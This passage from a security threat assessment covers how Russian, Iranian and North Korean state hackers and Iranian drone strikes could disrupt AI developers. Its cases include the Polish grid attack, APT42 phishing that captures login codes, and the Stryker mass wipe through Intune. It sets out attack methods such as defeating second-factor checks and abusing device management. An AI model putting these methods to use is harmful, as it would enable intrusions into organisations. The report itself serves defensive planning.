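Early reports blamed Sandworm. ESET attributed DynoWiper to the group with medium confidence, because it resembled a wiper Sandworm had used in Ukraine and the hackers distributed it in a similar way. *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, attributed the attack with moderate confidence to ELECTRUM, Dragos' name for a group that overlaps with Sandworm.

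CERT Polska thought the similarities between the wipers were too general to identify their author. It found that the hacked servers and routers the attackers had worked through largely matched those of a different group, which CrowdStrike calls Berserk Bear. That group had previously shown interest in energy companies, but nobody had publicly linked it to a destructive attack before.

In July 2026 the UK and the EU attributed the attack to the FSB's Centre 16. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* says the centre also controls Turla. The Kremlin denies carrying out offensive cyber operations.

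Attribution to the FSB is now better supported, because the governments' conclusion fits CERT Polska's evidence about the infrastructure. That evidence doesn't rule out GRU involvement. ESET attributed only the wiper to Sandworm, couldn't see how the hackers first got in, and noted that another group had prepared access for Sandworm in Ukraine. An AI developer shouldn't assume that only Sandworm would sabotage its systems, or that a Russian group that has only spied so far won't turn to sabotage.

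### Russian activity against cloud customers and utilities

Sandworm, or hackers close to it, have also gained access to systems that run in Amazon's cloud. AWS's *Amazon Threat Intelligence identifies Russian cyber threat group targeting Western critical infrastructure* (2025) describes a campaign that began in 2021 and was continuing in December 2025. Amazon connects it to the GRU with high confidence, citing servers that overlap with Sandworm's.

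The hackers broke into network devices that Amazon's customers had misconfigured, including some that ran as software on rented Amazon servers. Such a device handles its owner's network traffic, so an intruder can record passwords as they pass through. Amazon inferred that the hackers did this because they later tried employees' credentials on the companies' online services. The login attempts that Amazon observed were unsuccessful. Energy companies were the main targets, but the hackers also tried to log in to the services of telecoms companies, and to source code repositories and collaboration platforms.

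This shows interest in the kinds of services AI developers use, but Amazon reports no sabotage and no weakness in its own cloud. Operators can protect the devices by keeping their management pages off the public internet and requiring more than a password to log in.

In 2026, most of the public evidence concerned power and other utilities. Computer Weekly's *Russia's cyber attacks on Polish utilities draws NCSC alert* reports that Britain's NCSC warned British utilities about Russian hackers after the Polish attack. In July, NSA, CISA and FBI's *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (2026) warned that Centre 16 was compromising networks in several critical sectors. The Record reports that its operators were scanning the internet for devices with factory or weak passwords, which had let the hackers do so much damage in Poland.

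Undersea cables are less relevant to training. Ships have damaged several cables in the Baltic Sea in recent years, and some European officials suspect sabotage, but it is hard to tell whether a ship dragged its anchor deliberately or by accident. A broken cable could slow an AI service for distant customers, but a training run inside one data centre would mostly continue.

### What hackers could damage in an AI data centre

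A blackout like the one Russian hackers caused in Ukraine in 2015 would probably not stop a well-prepared data centre, which has batteries and generators. The hackers would also have to disable the backup power, as they tried to do to the Ukrainian power companies' servers. The remote controls for batteries and generators should therefore be on a network that outsiders and ordinary office computers can't reach. Some AI data centres generate power on site, which makes them less dependent on the grid but gives attackers more industrial controllers to interfere with.

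**Cooling controls.** AI chips packed closely together can overheat within minutes if the cooling pumps stop. The chips normally slow down or switch off before they are damaged, so the most likely loss is computing time. At the smaller Polish plant, the hackers locked controllers from a family of devices that also run pumps and valves in other buildings. The hackers also connected to two drives that set the speed of electric motors, but CERT Polska couldn't determine whether they changed anything.

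Saved copies of the controllers' programs shortened the outage in Poland, so a data centre should keep offline copies of its own controllers' programs. It should also restrict the connections that power companies and cooling contractors use for maintenance. CERT Polska recommends that organisations trust a private mobile network no more than the internet if they can't check the network's security.

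**Management networks.** Besides using the wiper, the hackers at the larger Polish plant opened a remote console, which lets an administrator control a server as if sitting in front of it, and used it to start a different operating system. They then overwrote parts of the server's disks. Security software on the server's usual operating system can't stop this, because that system isn't running.

AI servers have remote consoles too, and an intruder who controlled the network that connects them could shut down thousands of machines at once. The Viasat attack shows how much damage hackers can do with a management system's ordinary functions. A data centre can reduce the risk by isolating this network and requiring a second person to approve any command that affects many machines.

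**Training checkpoints.** A developer regularly saves copies of a model's state during training, called checkpoints, so that it can resume from the latest one after a fault. If hackers delete the latest checkpoints, the developer has to resume from an older one or start again. Intruders with months of access could also find the backups and damage them first. The developer therefore needs some copies that no account on the training network can change or delete, and needs to test that they work.

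### What an interruption would cost

A rough estimate of the cost of stopping a training run is:

Cost = N × p × (d + c)

Here N is the number of accelerators, the specialised chips used for training, and p is the hourly price of using one. The run stops for d hours, and the developer has to repeat the c hours of training done since the last surviving checkpoint.

If a training run uses 100,000 accelerators at $3 an hour each, every lost hour costs $300,000. The table assumes that the developer saves a checkpoint every hour and loses a full hour's work if the newest checkpoint survives.

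| Scenario | Hours stopped | Hours to repeat | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid and backup power fail for 3 hours, and restarting takes 6 | 9 | 1 | $3.0 million |
| Hackers lock the cooling controllers for two days | 48 | 1 | $14.7 million |
| Hackers wipe the servers, but the newest checkpoint survives | 168 | 1 | $50.7 million |
| Hackers wipe the servers, and the newest surviving checkpoint is a week old | 168 | 168 | $100.8 million |
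| The same, but rebuilding takes 30 days | 720 | 168 | $266.4 million |

The three-hour power cut matches the outage at one of the Ukrainian companies in 2015. The week and the month are roughly how long the Pennsylvania hospitals took to recover from NotPetya. The restart time and the two-day cooling failure are guesses. The estimates leave out repairs, ruined hardware, lost sales and the advantage a delay might give a competitor.

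A short power cut would cost a developer less than $10 million, RAND's upper budget for an OC4 operation. Sabotage doesn't have to pay for itself, but a state would have little reason to spend a year preparing an attack whose damage the developer could repair by the next morning. Destroying servers and checkpoints together would do far more harm. The loss in the fourth scenario exceeds the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4. Half of that loss comes from the old checkpoint, so protecting recent copies would be one of the cheapest ways to limit the damage.

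### Would Russia take the risk?

Sandworm still attacks frequently. In 2025, ESET investigated more than ten destructive incidents that it attributes to the group, almost all of them in Ukraine. Russia is already fighting Ukraine openly, so Ukraine can't do much more to retaliate than it is already doing. The United States, however, could respond to a deliberate attack on a major AI company with sanctions, cyber operations or more military help for Ukraine.

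The Polish attack weakens this argument, because Poland belongs to both NATO and the EU. The public response took more than six months and consisted mainly of blame and sanctions. Britain sanctioned 24 people and organisations, including three senior GRU figures, but the EU did not put Centre 16 itself on its sanctions list, according to OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts*. Russian commanders might conclude that a failed attack on an ally would bring little punishment. They know less about how Western governments would have responded if people had died in the cold.

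Criminal charges haven't stopped Sandworm either. The group has released many new wipers since the 2020 US indictment, and the six officers charged can avoid arrest by staying in Russia.

Hackers can also make retaliation harder by disguising an attack. In October 2022 Sandworm attacked logistics companies in Ukraine and Poland with malware that looked like ordinary ransomware. Microsoft and ESET still identified the group, but a government may hesitate to respond while it is unsure who was responsible.

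Russian hackers have shown most of the skills they would need to interrupt an AI data centre, though nobody has publicly shown that they could get into a well-defended one. A deliberate attack on a data centre in the United States seems unlikely unless relations get much worse. It is easier to imagine a repeat of NotPetya, in which malware meant for someone else hits an AI developer, or Russian hackers keeping long-term access to a developer's network for use in a crisis. Such an intrusion would look like espionage at first, so a developer that finds Russian hackers in its network should check its power, cooling and backup systems as well as its files.

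## How do Iranian hackers spy on researchers and wipe company systems?

The Iranian hackers who spy on academics mostly work for the IRGC, while the best-known wiping attack of 2026 came from a group tied to the intelligence ministry, the MOIS. Each agency does some spying and some wiping, and both usually start with a stolen login.

### How APT42 captures a login

APT42 is Mandiant's name for a group of hackers it believes work for the IRGC's intelligence organisation. The group overlaps with the one other companies call Charming Kitten. *Uncharmed* (Rozmann, Koksal et al., 2024) describes how APT42 got into the Microsoft cloud accounts of legal and non-profit organisations in the US and UK in 2022 and 2023.

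The hackers first wrote to their targets posing as senior staff of well-known institutions, in one case from a web address that differed from the real one by a single letter. They invited people to real conferences and sometimes corresponded with them for weeks. Only after that, they sent a link to a fake Microsoft login page that recorded the target's password.

They still had to get past the second login check. In one intrusion, they tried to collect the code with a fake page, and when that failed, they succeeded by sending login prompts to the victim. In another, they probably captured a code sent by text message and chose "keep me signed in" to avoid needing another. They also created an "app password" for at least one account. Microsoft offers these for old programs that can't handle a second check, so an intruder who has one can log in again without passing that check.

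Once inside, the hackers looked for documents about Iran's foreign affairs and the Persian Gulf. They relied mainly on Microsoft's own features and free tools, which gave security software little to detect. After reading the documents, they cleared the browser history.

#### The 2025 campaign against computer scientists

APT42 also targets scientists. In November 2023 it targeted a nuclear physics professor at a major Israeli university, and in June 2025, after war broke out between Israel and Iran, it turned to computer scientists. The hackers contacted experts at leading Israeli universities by email and WhatsApp, posing as fictitious employees of cybersecurity companies, according to Check Point Research's *Iranian Educated Manticore Targets Leading Tech Academics* (2025). Educated Manticore is the Israeli security company's name for APT42.

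The hackers never included a link in their first message. In one WhatsApp message, they cited the war as a reason to meet urgently and suggested Tel Aviv. Check Point thinks the invitation may have been meant to hurry the target into an online meeting, but it doesn't rule out a physical threat.

The hackers asked for the target's email address before sending a link, so that their fake Google login page could display it, as a real one often does. The page could imitate about a dozen of Google's login steps. It immediately sent the passwords and codes that targets entered to the hackers, who could use them on the real site before the codes expired. It also transmitted every keystroke, so the hackers received part of a password even if the target became suspicious and stopped typing.

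Some targets noticed something was wrong. One email spelled the sender's name two ways, and another target refused to use a meeting link because it asked for a password. Check Point doesn't say how many victims there were, but it says the hackers had used more than 130 web addresses for phishing since January, so these professors were probably a small part of a larger operation.

### The university thefts

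Iranian hackers had used a similar trick on a much larger scale a decade earlier. In March 2018, US prosecutors charged nine Iranians connected to the Mabna Institute, an Iranian company, with stealing research for the IRGC and for universities in Iran. The hackers emailed professors, posing as fellow academics who had enjoyed one of their articles. Each email linked to a copy of the professor's university login page.

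According to the indictment, the hackers targeted more than 100,000 professors' accounts between 2013 and 2017 and got into about 8,000 of them. The victims worked at 144 universities in the US and 176 in 21 other countries. The hackers took 31.5 terabytes of papers and data, and sold some of the material and the stolen library logins through two Iranian websites.

The defendants were in Iran, so the charges were unlikely to lead to a trial, but they show that Iran's interest in foreign research goes well beyond documents about Iran.

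### Researchers' personal accounts

AI researchers are easy to approach this way because they publish their email addresses on papers and strangers often invite them to give talks or collaborate. If a hacker writes to a personal account, the employer's security team can't see the message. That account may also contain draft papers or saved passwords, or serve as the recovery address for another account.

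Even people who get excellent security advice can lose control of a personal email account. Handala, the MOIS-linked persona behind the 2026 wiping attacks, compromised the FBI director's personal email, according to *Iran-linked Handala hacking group sends bouquets and letters to Israel polling sites* (Combs, 2026).

APT42's known searches mostly concern Iran and the Middle East, so an AI developer's policy staff and any critics of the Iranian government who work there might be at greater risk than the engineers who train models. But the hackers who stole university research took it from many fields, so the engineers could be targets too.

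A passkey or hardware key would defeat the fake Google page, but it helps much less if the account still accepts codes from text messages or an authenticator app, because the attackers can use the page to request those instead. Employees should turn off these weaker methods on their personal accounts too, and the company could pay for the keys. On work accounts, administrators can turn off app passwords. None of this helps if a researcher emails an unpublished result to a friendly stranger, so researchers would do well to check unexpected invitations through a phone number or address they found independently.

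### From Saudi Aramco to Las Vegas

Iran's best-known wiping attacks began on 15 August 2012, when malware called Shamoon wiped data from about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, while many employees were away for a religious holiday. A previously unknown group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed the attack, but US officials blamed Iran, whose own oil industry had been hit by a wiper a few months earlier. Oil kept flowing because the production systems were on separate networks, and Aramco restored its main internal services in about ten days.

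The attack on Las Vegas Sands in February 2014 had a more personal motive. Sheldon Adelson, who controlled the casino company, had suggested a few months earlier that the US should explode a nuclear weapon in the Iranian desert as a warning. Hackers got in through a web server at the company's casino in Pennsylvania, found the login of an engineer who had visited from Las Vegas, and used it to reach the main network. They wiped thousands of machines, and the damage reportedly cost at least $40 million. James Clapper, then US director of national intelligence, publicly blamed Iran a year later.

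Sands is the closer precedent for an AI developer. It ran no critical infrastructure and had no part in a war, and the hackers chose it because of something its owner had said.

### The attack on Stryker

The United States and Iran went to war on 28 February 2026. On 11 March, hackers disrupted the worldwide operations of Stryker, a Michigan company that makes hospital beds, implants and surgical robots. Many employees couldn't work and went home, according to Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026). The pro-Iran group Handala claimed responsibility and called the attack retaliation for cyberattacks on Iran's allies.

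#### How a management tool can erase a company's machines

Large companies enrol laptops and phones in a management service instead of setting up each one by hand. The service can remotely install programs, change settings, and lock a device or erase it, for example if it is lost. Devices carry out these commands because they are configured to trust the service. An administrator can usually send the same command to many devices at once.

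Stryker managed its devices with Microsoft's Intune. According to TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*, the hackers took over an Intune administrator's account and used it to create a Global Administrator, the most powerful type of account in Microsoft's cloud. They then used Intune to wipe almost 80,000 devices within hours.

That description comes from a single unnamed source who spoke to the news site BleepingComputer. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) give no number of devices, and Cybersecurity Dive reports only that the hackers abused Intune and wiped thousands of company devices. The method is therefore better established than the figure of 80,000. Nobody has explained publicly how the hackers obtained the first account.

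Stryker at first said it had found no malware, while the US Justice Department described a destructive malware attack. On 23 March, Stryker reported that investigators had found a malicious file that the hackers used to run commands and hide their activity. The file couldn't spread. Both descriptions make sense if the hackers used malware to stay hidden and the company's own management service to do the damage.

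#### How long recovery took

Stryker's first filing with US regulators, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, gave no date for a full recovery. Four days after the attack, the company was still taking orders by hand. Some patients who needed custom implants had their operations rescheduled because of shipping delays.

Stryker's factories were fully operational again in the week of 1 April, about three weeks after the attack, according to MarketBeat. When the company announced its second-quarter results, its chief executive said it had been "knocked out for almost an entire month", and expected the resulting backlog to reach a manageable level only by the end of the third quarter, MedTech Dive reports.

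Erased laptops are a big problem even when the data is safe elsewhere, because restoring them takes so much work. If a technician needs half an hour per device, 80,000 devices take 40,000 hours, or a year's work for about 20 people. Employees can do some of this work themselves, but not if the phones they use to confirm logins have been erased too.

Stryker's sales in the first quarter, when the attack happened, were $6.02 billion, about $310 million less than analysts had expected, according to *Stryker results miss after Q1 cyberattack, company sticks with guidance* (Newmarker, 2026). The company expected to recover most of the sales lost to the attack during the year and kept its annual forecast.

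The company's products that ran in Amazon's and Google's clouds kept working because they were separate from its Microsoft systems. A similar attack on an AI developer might spare the training servers, which seldom use the same management tools as office laptops. The engineers would still have trouble running those servers without working laptops.

### Why the hackers pose as activists

Handala presents itself as a pro-Palestinian activist group and takes its name from a Palestinian cartoon character. Check Point Research's *Handala Hack* (2026) identifies it as a persona of Void Manticore, a group affiliated with Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS). The same hackers have used the name Homeland Justice against Albania and Karma against Israel. The evidence linking these names includes code reused in their wipers and some attacks in which the hackers signed messages in the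 victim's network as Karma, then leaked the stolen files as Handala.

A persona lets Iran hurt an opponent without admitting responsibility. On the day of the Stryker attack, no US agency had confirmed that Iranians were behind it. By 19 March the Justice Department had seized four of the personas' web domains and attributed them to the MOIS, citing shared leak sites and Iranian internet addresses. US officials had to spend that week establishing who was responsible before they could respond publicly.

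The hackers also use the persona to frighten people. Handala published the names and personal details of about 190 people linked to the Israeli military or government, and warned that it knew where they lived. It emailed death threats to two critics of the Iranian government, claimed to have passed their addresses to a Mexican drug cartel and offered $250,000 for their murder. The persona also lets Iran's state broadcaster praise the hackers without admitting that they work for the state. PressTV's *Handala warns of expanded cyber campaign against US critical infrastructure* (2026) calls the group "heroic".

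#### How far to believe their claims

| Handala's claim | What other sources report |
|---|---|
| It wiped more than 200,000 Stryker systems | Almost 80,000 devices, according to one unnamed source |
| It took 50 terabytes of Stryker's data | Investigators found no evidence of any theft, according to TechRadar |
| It forced Stryker to close offices in 79 countries | Stryker confirmed a global disruption, but no count of offices |
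| It broke into water utilities in California | No utility had confirmed it |

The evidence on stolen data conflicts. The Record reports that Handala posted information taken from Stryker on one of its own websites. The hackers may have stolen a little data and exaggerated the amount. Kanchwala's *Iran-Linked Hackers Claim Breach of California Water Systems* reports that the June 2026 breach claim rests on screenshots of dashboards and billing records. A screenshot can show that somebody saw a control panel, but it doesn't prove that they could change the water supply.

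There is no good count of how many such claims are false, and these four are too few to estimate a rate. SentinelOne's *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape*, a mid-2026 assessment, says the personas magnify technical effects. But their claims are sometimes accurate. In 2012 the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed to have hit 30,000 computers, and Aramco gave the same figure.

Handala could therefore claim to have stolen an AI developer's model weights, and the developer would have to say quickly whether the claim was true. It could do so only if it already kept reliable records of who read the weights and how much data left the network. Those records should be stored where the main network's administrators can't erase them.

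### Attacks timed to political events

Handala often ties its actions to current events. It presented the California claim as revenge for US air strikes that had destroyed reservoirs in southern Iran. In October 2026 it sent bouquets and letters to polling places in Israel, and in November it threatened Israel's electricity and water if Israel attacked Iran, according to Walla's *בלי חשמל ובלי מים* (2026), an Israeli news report. Homeland Justice leaked Albanian government documents in 2022, apparently because Albania supported an Iranian opposition group.

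The hackers may choose the date of an attack long after they break in. Check Point found that in one recent wiping attack, they had probably had access for several months. In the last few hours before the wipe, they only tested whether their stolen passwords still worked. It is unclear whether Void Manticore broke in itself, since it has also used criminal services to get into networks.

A new military contract, a senior executive's remarks about Iran, or renewed fighting would be a likely trigger for an Iranian attack on an AI developer. Any of these would be a good time for the company to restrict remote access and assign more people to monitoring. But intruders may already have been inside for months when a war starts, so the company has to search for them in quieter periods as well.

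### Protecting the tools that can erase everything

A week after the Stryker attack, CISA (2026) advised companies to require a second administrator's approval for device wiping and other high-impact actions. A hacker who stole one administrator's password then couldn't carry out a mass wipe alone. CISA also recommends phishing-resistant login for administrators and limiting each one to the permissions they need. An employee who replaces lost phones in London, for example, doesn't need permission to erase laptops in California.

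An intruder who can create new administrators, as the hackers reportedly did at Stryker, might get around the second approval by creating the account that grants it. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports that Microsoft therefore advises companies to require approval for changing administrators' roles and running scripts on devices, as well as for wiping them. A company should also restrict who can create a Global Administrator and set up an alert for when one is created.

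Hackers can also wipe a company's systems without using device-management services. Check Point has seen Void Manticore use four wiping methods in parallel. The group spread its wipers through the Windows system that distributes settings to office computers. It also used a victim's own web browser to download VeraCrypt, a legitimate encryption program, and then locked the disks with it. In some attacks, the hackers logged in and deleted files by hand. They have deleted virtual machines, the software-based computers that many companies run on shared servers, in the same way.

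A single account in an AI developer's cloud console may also be able to delete storage, code and running servers, so those actions need a second approval too. Because one of these controls will eventually fail, the developer's code and office systems need the same protected backups as its training checkpoints, with some copies kept offline. It would also be sensible to keep a few laptops and security keys in a locked cupboard, not enrolled in the management service, so that somebody can still log in after a mass wipe and begin the recovery.

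### Is Iran's capability modest?

Check Point describes Handala's methods as relatively simple and aimed at quick, opportunistic wins. The hackers work largely by hand, with public tools, and have become careless since the war began, sometimes connecting to victims directly from Iranian internet addresses. The attack on Stryker looks like OC2 or OC3 on RAND's scale, although that depends on how the hackers got the first account.

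SentinelOne also finds the threat less dramatic than public discussion suggests. Its researchers think Iranian hackers are more likely to keep stealing passwords and abusing contractors' access than to launch a large-scale attack on the US power grid, according to Antipov's (2026) Russian-language summary, *Хакеры кричат «мы всё уничтожили», компании отвечают «да так, у Microsoft глюк»*. They have seen no public evidence that Iran is preparing to disable several industries at once.

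Other evidence suggests more skill and persistence. In early 2026, a newly identified group linked to Iran got into Israeli government and IT organisations using control software that researchers had not seen before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Iran-Nexus Hacking Group Targets Israel Government and IT Sectors*. In April, US agencies reported that Iran-linked hackers had interfered with industrial controllers at water and energy sites, causing disruption and financial losses in several cases. The Stryker attack took place while Iran was largely cut off from the internet. That cutoff lasted 47 days and ended in mid-April, according to Unit 42 (2026).

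Iran's hackers probably have only modest technical skill, but they can do more damage than that suggests. RAND's budget for an OC3 operation goes up to $1 million, while Stryker's sales for the quarter fell about $310 million short of forecasts. The attack could do so much damage because a single administrator's account had so much power. Iran can also hurt technology companies without hacking them, as it did in the same war when its drones struck Amazon's data centres.

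An AI developer that requires two people to approve a mass deletion and keeps backups offline would be a much harder target for these hackers, but they could still look for a weaker supplier. Handala consistently targets IT and service providers to obtain logins, so the developer should check for the same safeguards at any contractor who can administer its machines.

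## What did Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres show?

One day into the war between Iran and the United States, Iranian drones began hitting data centres owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. They directly hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Analysts think this was the first deliberate air attack on data centres (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

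### What happened on 1 and 2 March

According to AWS, objects struck the first Emirati data centre at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on 1 March, mid-afternoon in the UAE, and started a fire. Firefighters shut off both the mains supply and the backup generators, which left the building without power. About 17 hours later, on the morning of 2 March in the Gulf, Amazon began investigating failures at the second Emirati site. The Bahrain site had failed minutes earlier, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), which reproduces Amazon's updates.

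Some accounts give different times, including *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. That paper, from the London defence institute RUSI, puts both strikes in the United Arab Emirates before sunrise on 1 March. A time-zone error may explain this for the first strike, which came before sunrise in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. It wouldn't explain the second, because that site didn't fail until about 10 p.m. Seattle time.

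The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. About 60 Amazon services failed or ran badly, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps in the region had outages.

### Why nearby backups failed

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, and each region into at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. The zones in a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*), close enough to exchange data with very little delay. If one zone has a fire or a power cut, the others can take over.

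Amazon's main storage service can survive the loss of one whole zone, and it kept working normally after the first strike. Customers who ran their programs in several zones had no interruption. Amazon advised everyone else to move to the other zones in the UAE, but then one of those failed too. Storage errors rose sharply, and the website that customers use to manage their systems stopped working properly. The third zone was still running, but customers couldn't start new machines there.

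The design relies on zones failing for unrelated reasons. Suppose each of three zones has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being down on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing at least two on the same day is about 3 in a million. That calculation doesn't hold in a war, because an attacker who hits one zone may also target another.

Customers needed a copy of their data in another region, preferably on another continent. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that most were running elsewhere again by September, using backups or data they could still reach. Laws that require companies to keep their data inside a country make this harder.

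### How long the damage lasted

Amazon at first expected repairs to take at least a day. On 30 April it expected them to take several months, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice from MongoDB, a database company whose customers had no way to recover data held only in Bahrain. On 15 September Amazon gave up on restoring anything stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three Emirati zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). Work on the other two Emirati zones was continuing.

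Amazon said the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and was more than its backup design could withstand. How the damage spread is less clear than what happened in March. Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a notice from a networking company, shows that a second Bahrain zone was already having problems by 24 March, but doesn't give the cause.

Another strike reportedly followed on 1 April. *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) attributes the report to the *Financial Times*, which cited one person familiar with the situation. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack but didn't name the company. *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (Business Today, 2026) reports that the strike hit the headquarters of Batelco, a telecoms company that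 manages Amazon systems there. In an undated statement, Amazon said only that the conflict had disrupted the region.

Two other claims rest on Iranian sources alone. State media said Iranian forces attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April. In July the IRGC said it had destroyed the central infrastructure of Amazon's Bahrain data centre with missiles. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on Amazon's public status page, but Amazon hadn't updated that page since April, so the lack of confirmation is weak evidence against the claim.

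### Did Iran aim at the data centres?

RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati sites on purpose. Iran had struck other targets in the Gulf fairly precisely, and a data centre is large. Two direct hits on buildings owned by the same company would also be an odd coincidence.

It is harder to tell whether Iran meant to hit the data centre in Bahrain. The Iranian news agency Fars said Iran had targeted the site to find out how such centres support enemy military and intelligence work. Amazon, which describes only a strike nearby, declined to comment on the claim. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers and What That Does*, an analysis by a doctoral researcher, says it is less clear that Iran meant to hit this one. A near miss could have been a deliberate attack or an accident, and Iran had an obvious reason to present an accident as a success.

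The claim that the sites supported the US military is also unproven. The US military does use Amazon's cloud, and Kahn cites reports that it used Anthropic's model Claude on that cloud for intelligence work during the strikes on Iran. But none of this work necessarily ran in the Gulf. US rules require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on US bases unless they get special permission, and the legal researchers whom Georgia Tech cites knew of none. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used these buildings.

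RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, hurt the technology companies that drive the US stock market, and disrupt daily life. Data centres are fragile and have no air defences of their own, so Iran may have hit them partly because they were easy targets. If these reasons mattered most, an AI developer could become a target even if it did no military work.

### Threats against OpenAI's site and others

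At the end of March, Iranian state media announced that Iran would target 18 companies, including the American firms Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Nvidia and Palantir. According to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026), the list included Cisco, Oracle, Nvidia and the Emirati AI company G42, which are partners with OpenAI in Stargate UAE, a large AI data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi.

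Days later, a senior IRGC officer threatened in a video to annihilate Stargate UAE if the US went ahead with attacks on Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to TNW's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). So Iran has explicitly threatened a site connected to a frontier AI developer. A September Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), describes the damage to Amazon's data centres but mentions Stargate only as a potential target.

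The threats have continued. In October, Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to attack cables, data centres and AI facilities if the war escalated sharply (Fortune, *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities*, 2026). In late November he threatened that, if the US launched new strikes, attacks on US-linked data centres in the Middle East could cause the century's greatest economic crisis (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026).

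Rezaei gave no evidence that Iran could do that much damage. Stephen N R, in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*, points out that Gulf countries have shown they can intercept attacks, and that the US will probably have about half of the world's data-centre market by 2030. But a few drones were enough to cause permanent data loss at Amazon, and an attack that small could seriously harm a single developer.

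### Did hackers help to find the targets?

No public evidence links the March strikes to Iranian hacking. Analyses by RUSI and Georgia Tech don't mention a link, but neither covers how Iran chose the buildings, so the omission is weak evidence that hackers played no part.

The Stargate video raises the question more directly. It included a map of the site, which lies near an air base that hosts US troops. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the location was correct and had not been public. Hackers could have found it in a contractor's email, for example. But the video used satellite imagery, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026), and the construction of a huge data centre is hard to hide from satellites. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that data centres need ample power and water, which narrows the search. An informant or a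 careless supplier could also have given the location away.

Hackers would be more useful than drones for learning what happens inside a data centre, such as which customers use it. If Fars was right that Iran attacked partly to find this out, Iran probably didn't already have a spy in the network who could tell it. Iran-linked hackers wiped Stryker's devices ten days after the first drone strike, but that shows only that both kinds of attack took place in the same war.

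### Why AI training is harder to move

An ordinary web service runs as many copies of the same program, each answering different users. If one site fails, the operator can start more copies on standard servers elsewhere. Training a large model, however, is a single job spread over thousands of accelerator chips, which have to combine their results before each new step. Distance slows this down, so developers usually put the chips close together. They can train across several sites, but only with very fast connections between them.

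| What the developer wants to save | Can it move? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | Yes, within hours | A copy or a working connection |
| Service that answers customers | Yes | Spare accelerators at another site |
| Training run | Yes, from the last checkpoint | A free cluster of similar size |
| Chips, cooling and power equipment | Not in an emergency | Replacements, which could take months or longer |

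A developer can easily copy the model itself to another site. A ten-terabyte checkpoint takes a little over two hours to send at 10 gigabits per second. The developer should send it before an attack, because firefighters may cut the power afterwards. The remote copy needs as much protection as the original, since every extra copy gives spies another chance to steal the weights.

Finding somewhere to use the checkpoint is much harder. The head of one of Amazon's partner companies told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce AI computing capacity is. A developer with a perfect backup could therefore have nowhere to run it. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt is a $30 billion project, so losing the hardware could cost far more than an interrupted training run.

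Attackers can shut down a data centre without hitting its chips. Data centres depend on cooling units and generators that often stand outdoors, and an analyst Kahn quotes says destroying some of the cooling units can take a whole site offline. Drones can fly over the fences and guards that keep out intruders on the ground.

### What companies have changed in the Gulf

Amazon has told customers to move their work out of the affected regions, but it says it will stay. In September it was replacing damaged equipment in the UAE and promised an update within months. It promised long-term support for Bahrain and an update in early 2027, which suggests customers there will have to wait longer.

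The biggest reported change is to the UAE's planned 5-gigawatt AI campus, whose first phase is Stargate. The original plan put everything on a single 26-square-kilometre site. Four people told Reuters that the project will now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are also considering underground halls, sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, blast-resistant concrete, and air defences against drones and missiles. The Straits Times reports that Stargate itself should go ahead with some extra protection.

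These plans aren't final, and the companies haven't confirmed them. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the details for security. OpenAI reported good progress and didn't mention any redesign.

Splitting the 5-gigawatt campus among ten sites would limit what one attack could destroy, but at Stargate's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, each site would still hold $15 billion of buildings and equipment. The smaller sites could serve customers well, because any of them can answer a request. They would be less convenient for a single huge training run, which would also depend on the connections between them.

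## How do North Korean hackers reach software developers through fake recruiters?

North Korean hackers pose as recruiters, offer programmers attractive jobs and send them a coding test that contains malware. Security researchers call this campaign Contagious Interview, and it began in 2022 or earlier. Most of its known targets work with cryptocurrency, but the method would work just as well on an engineer at an AI company.

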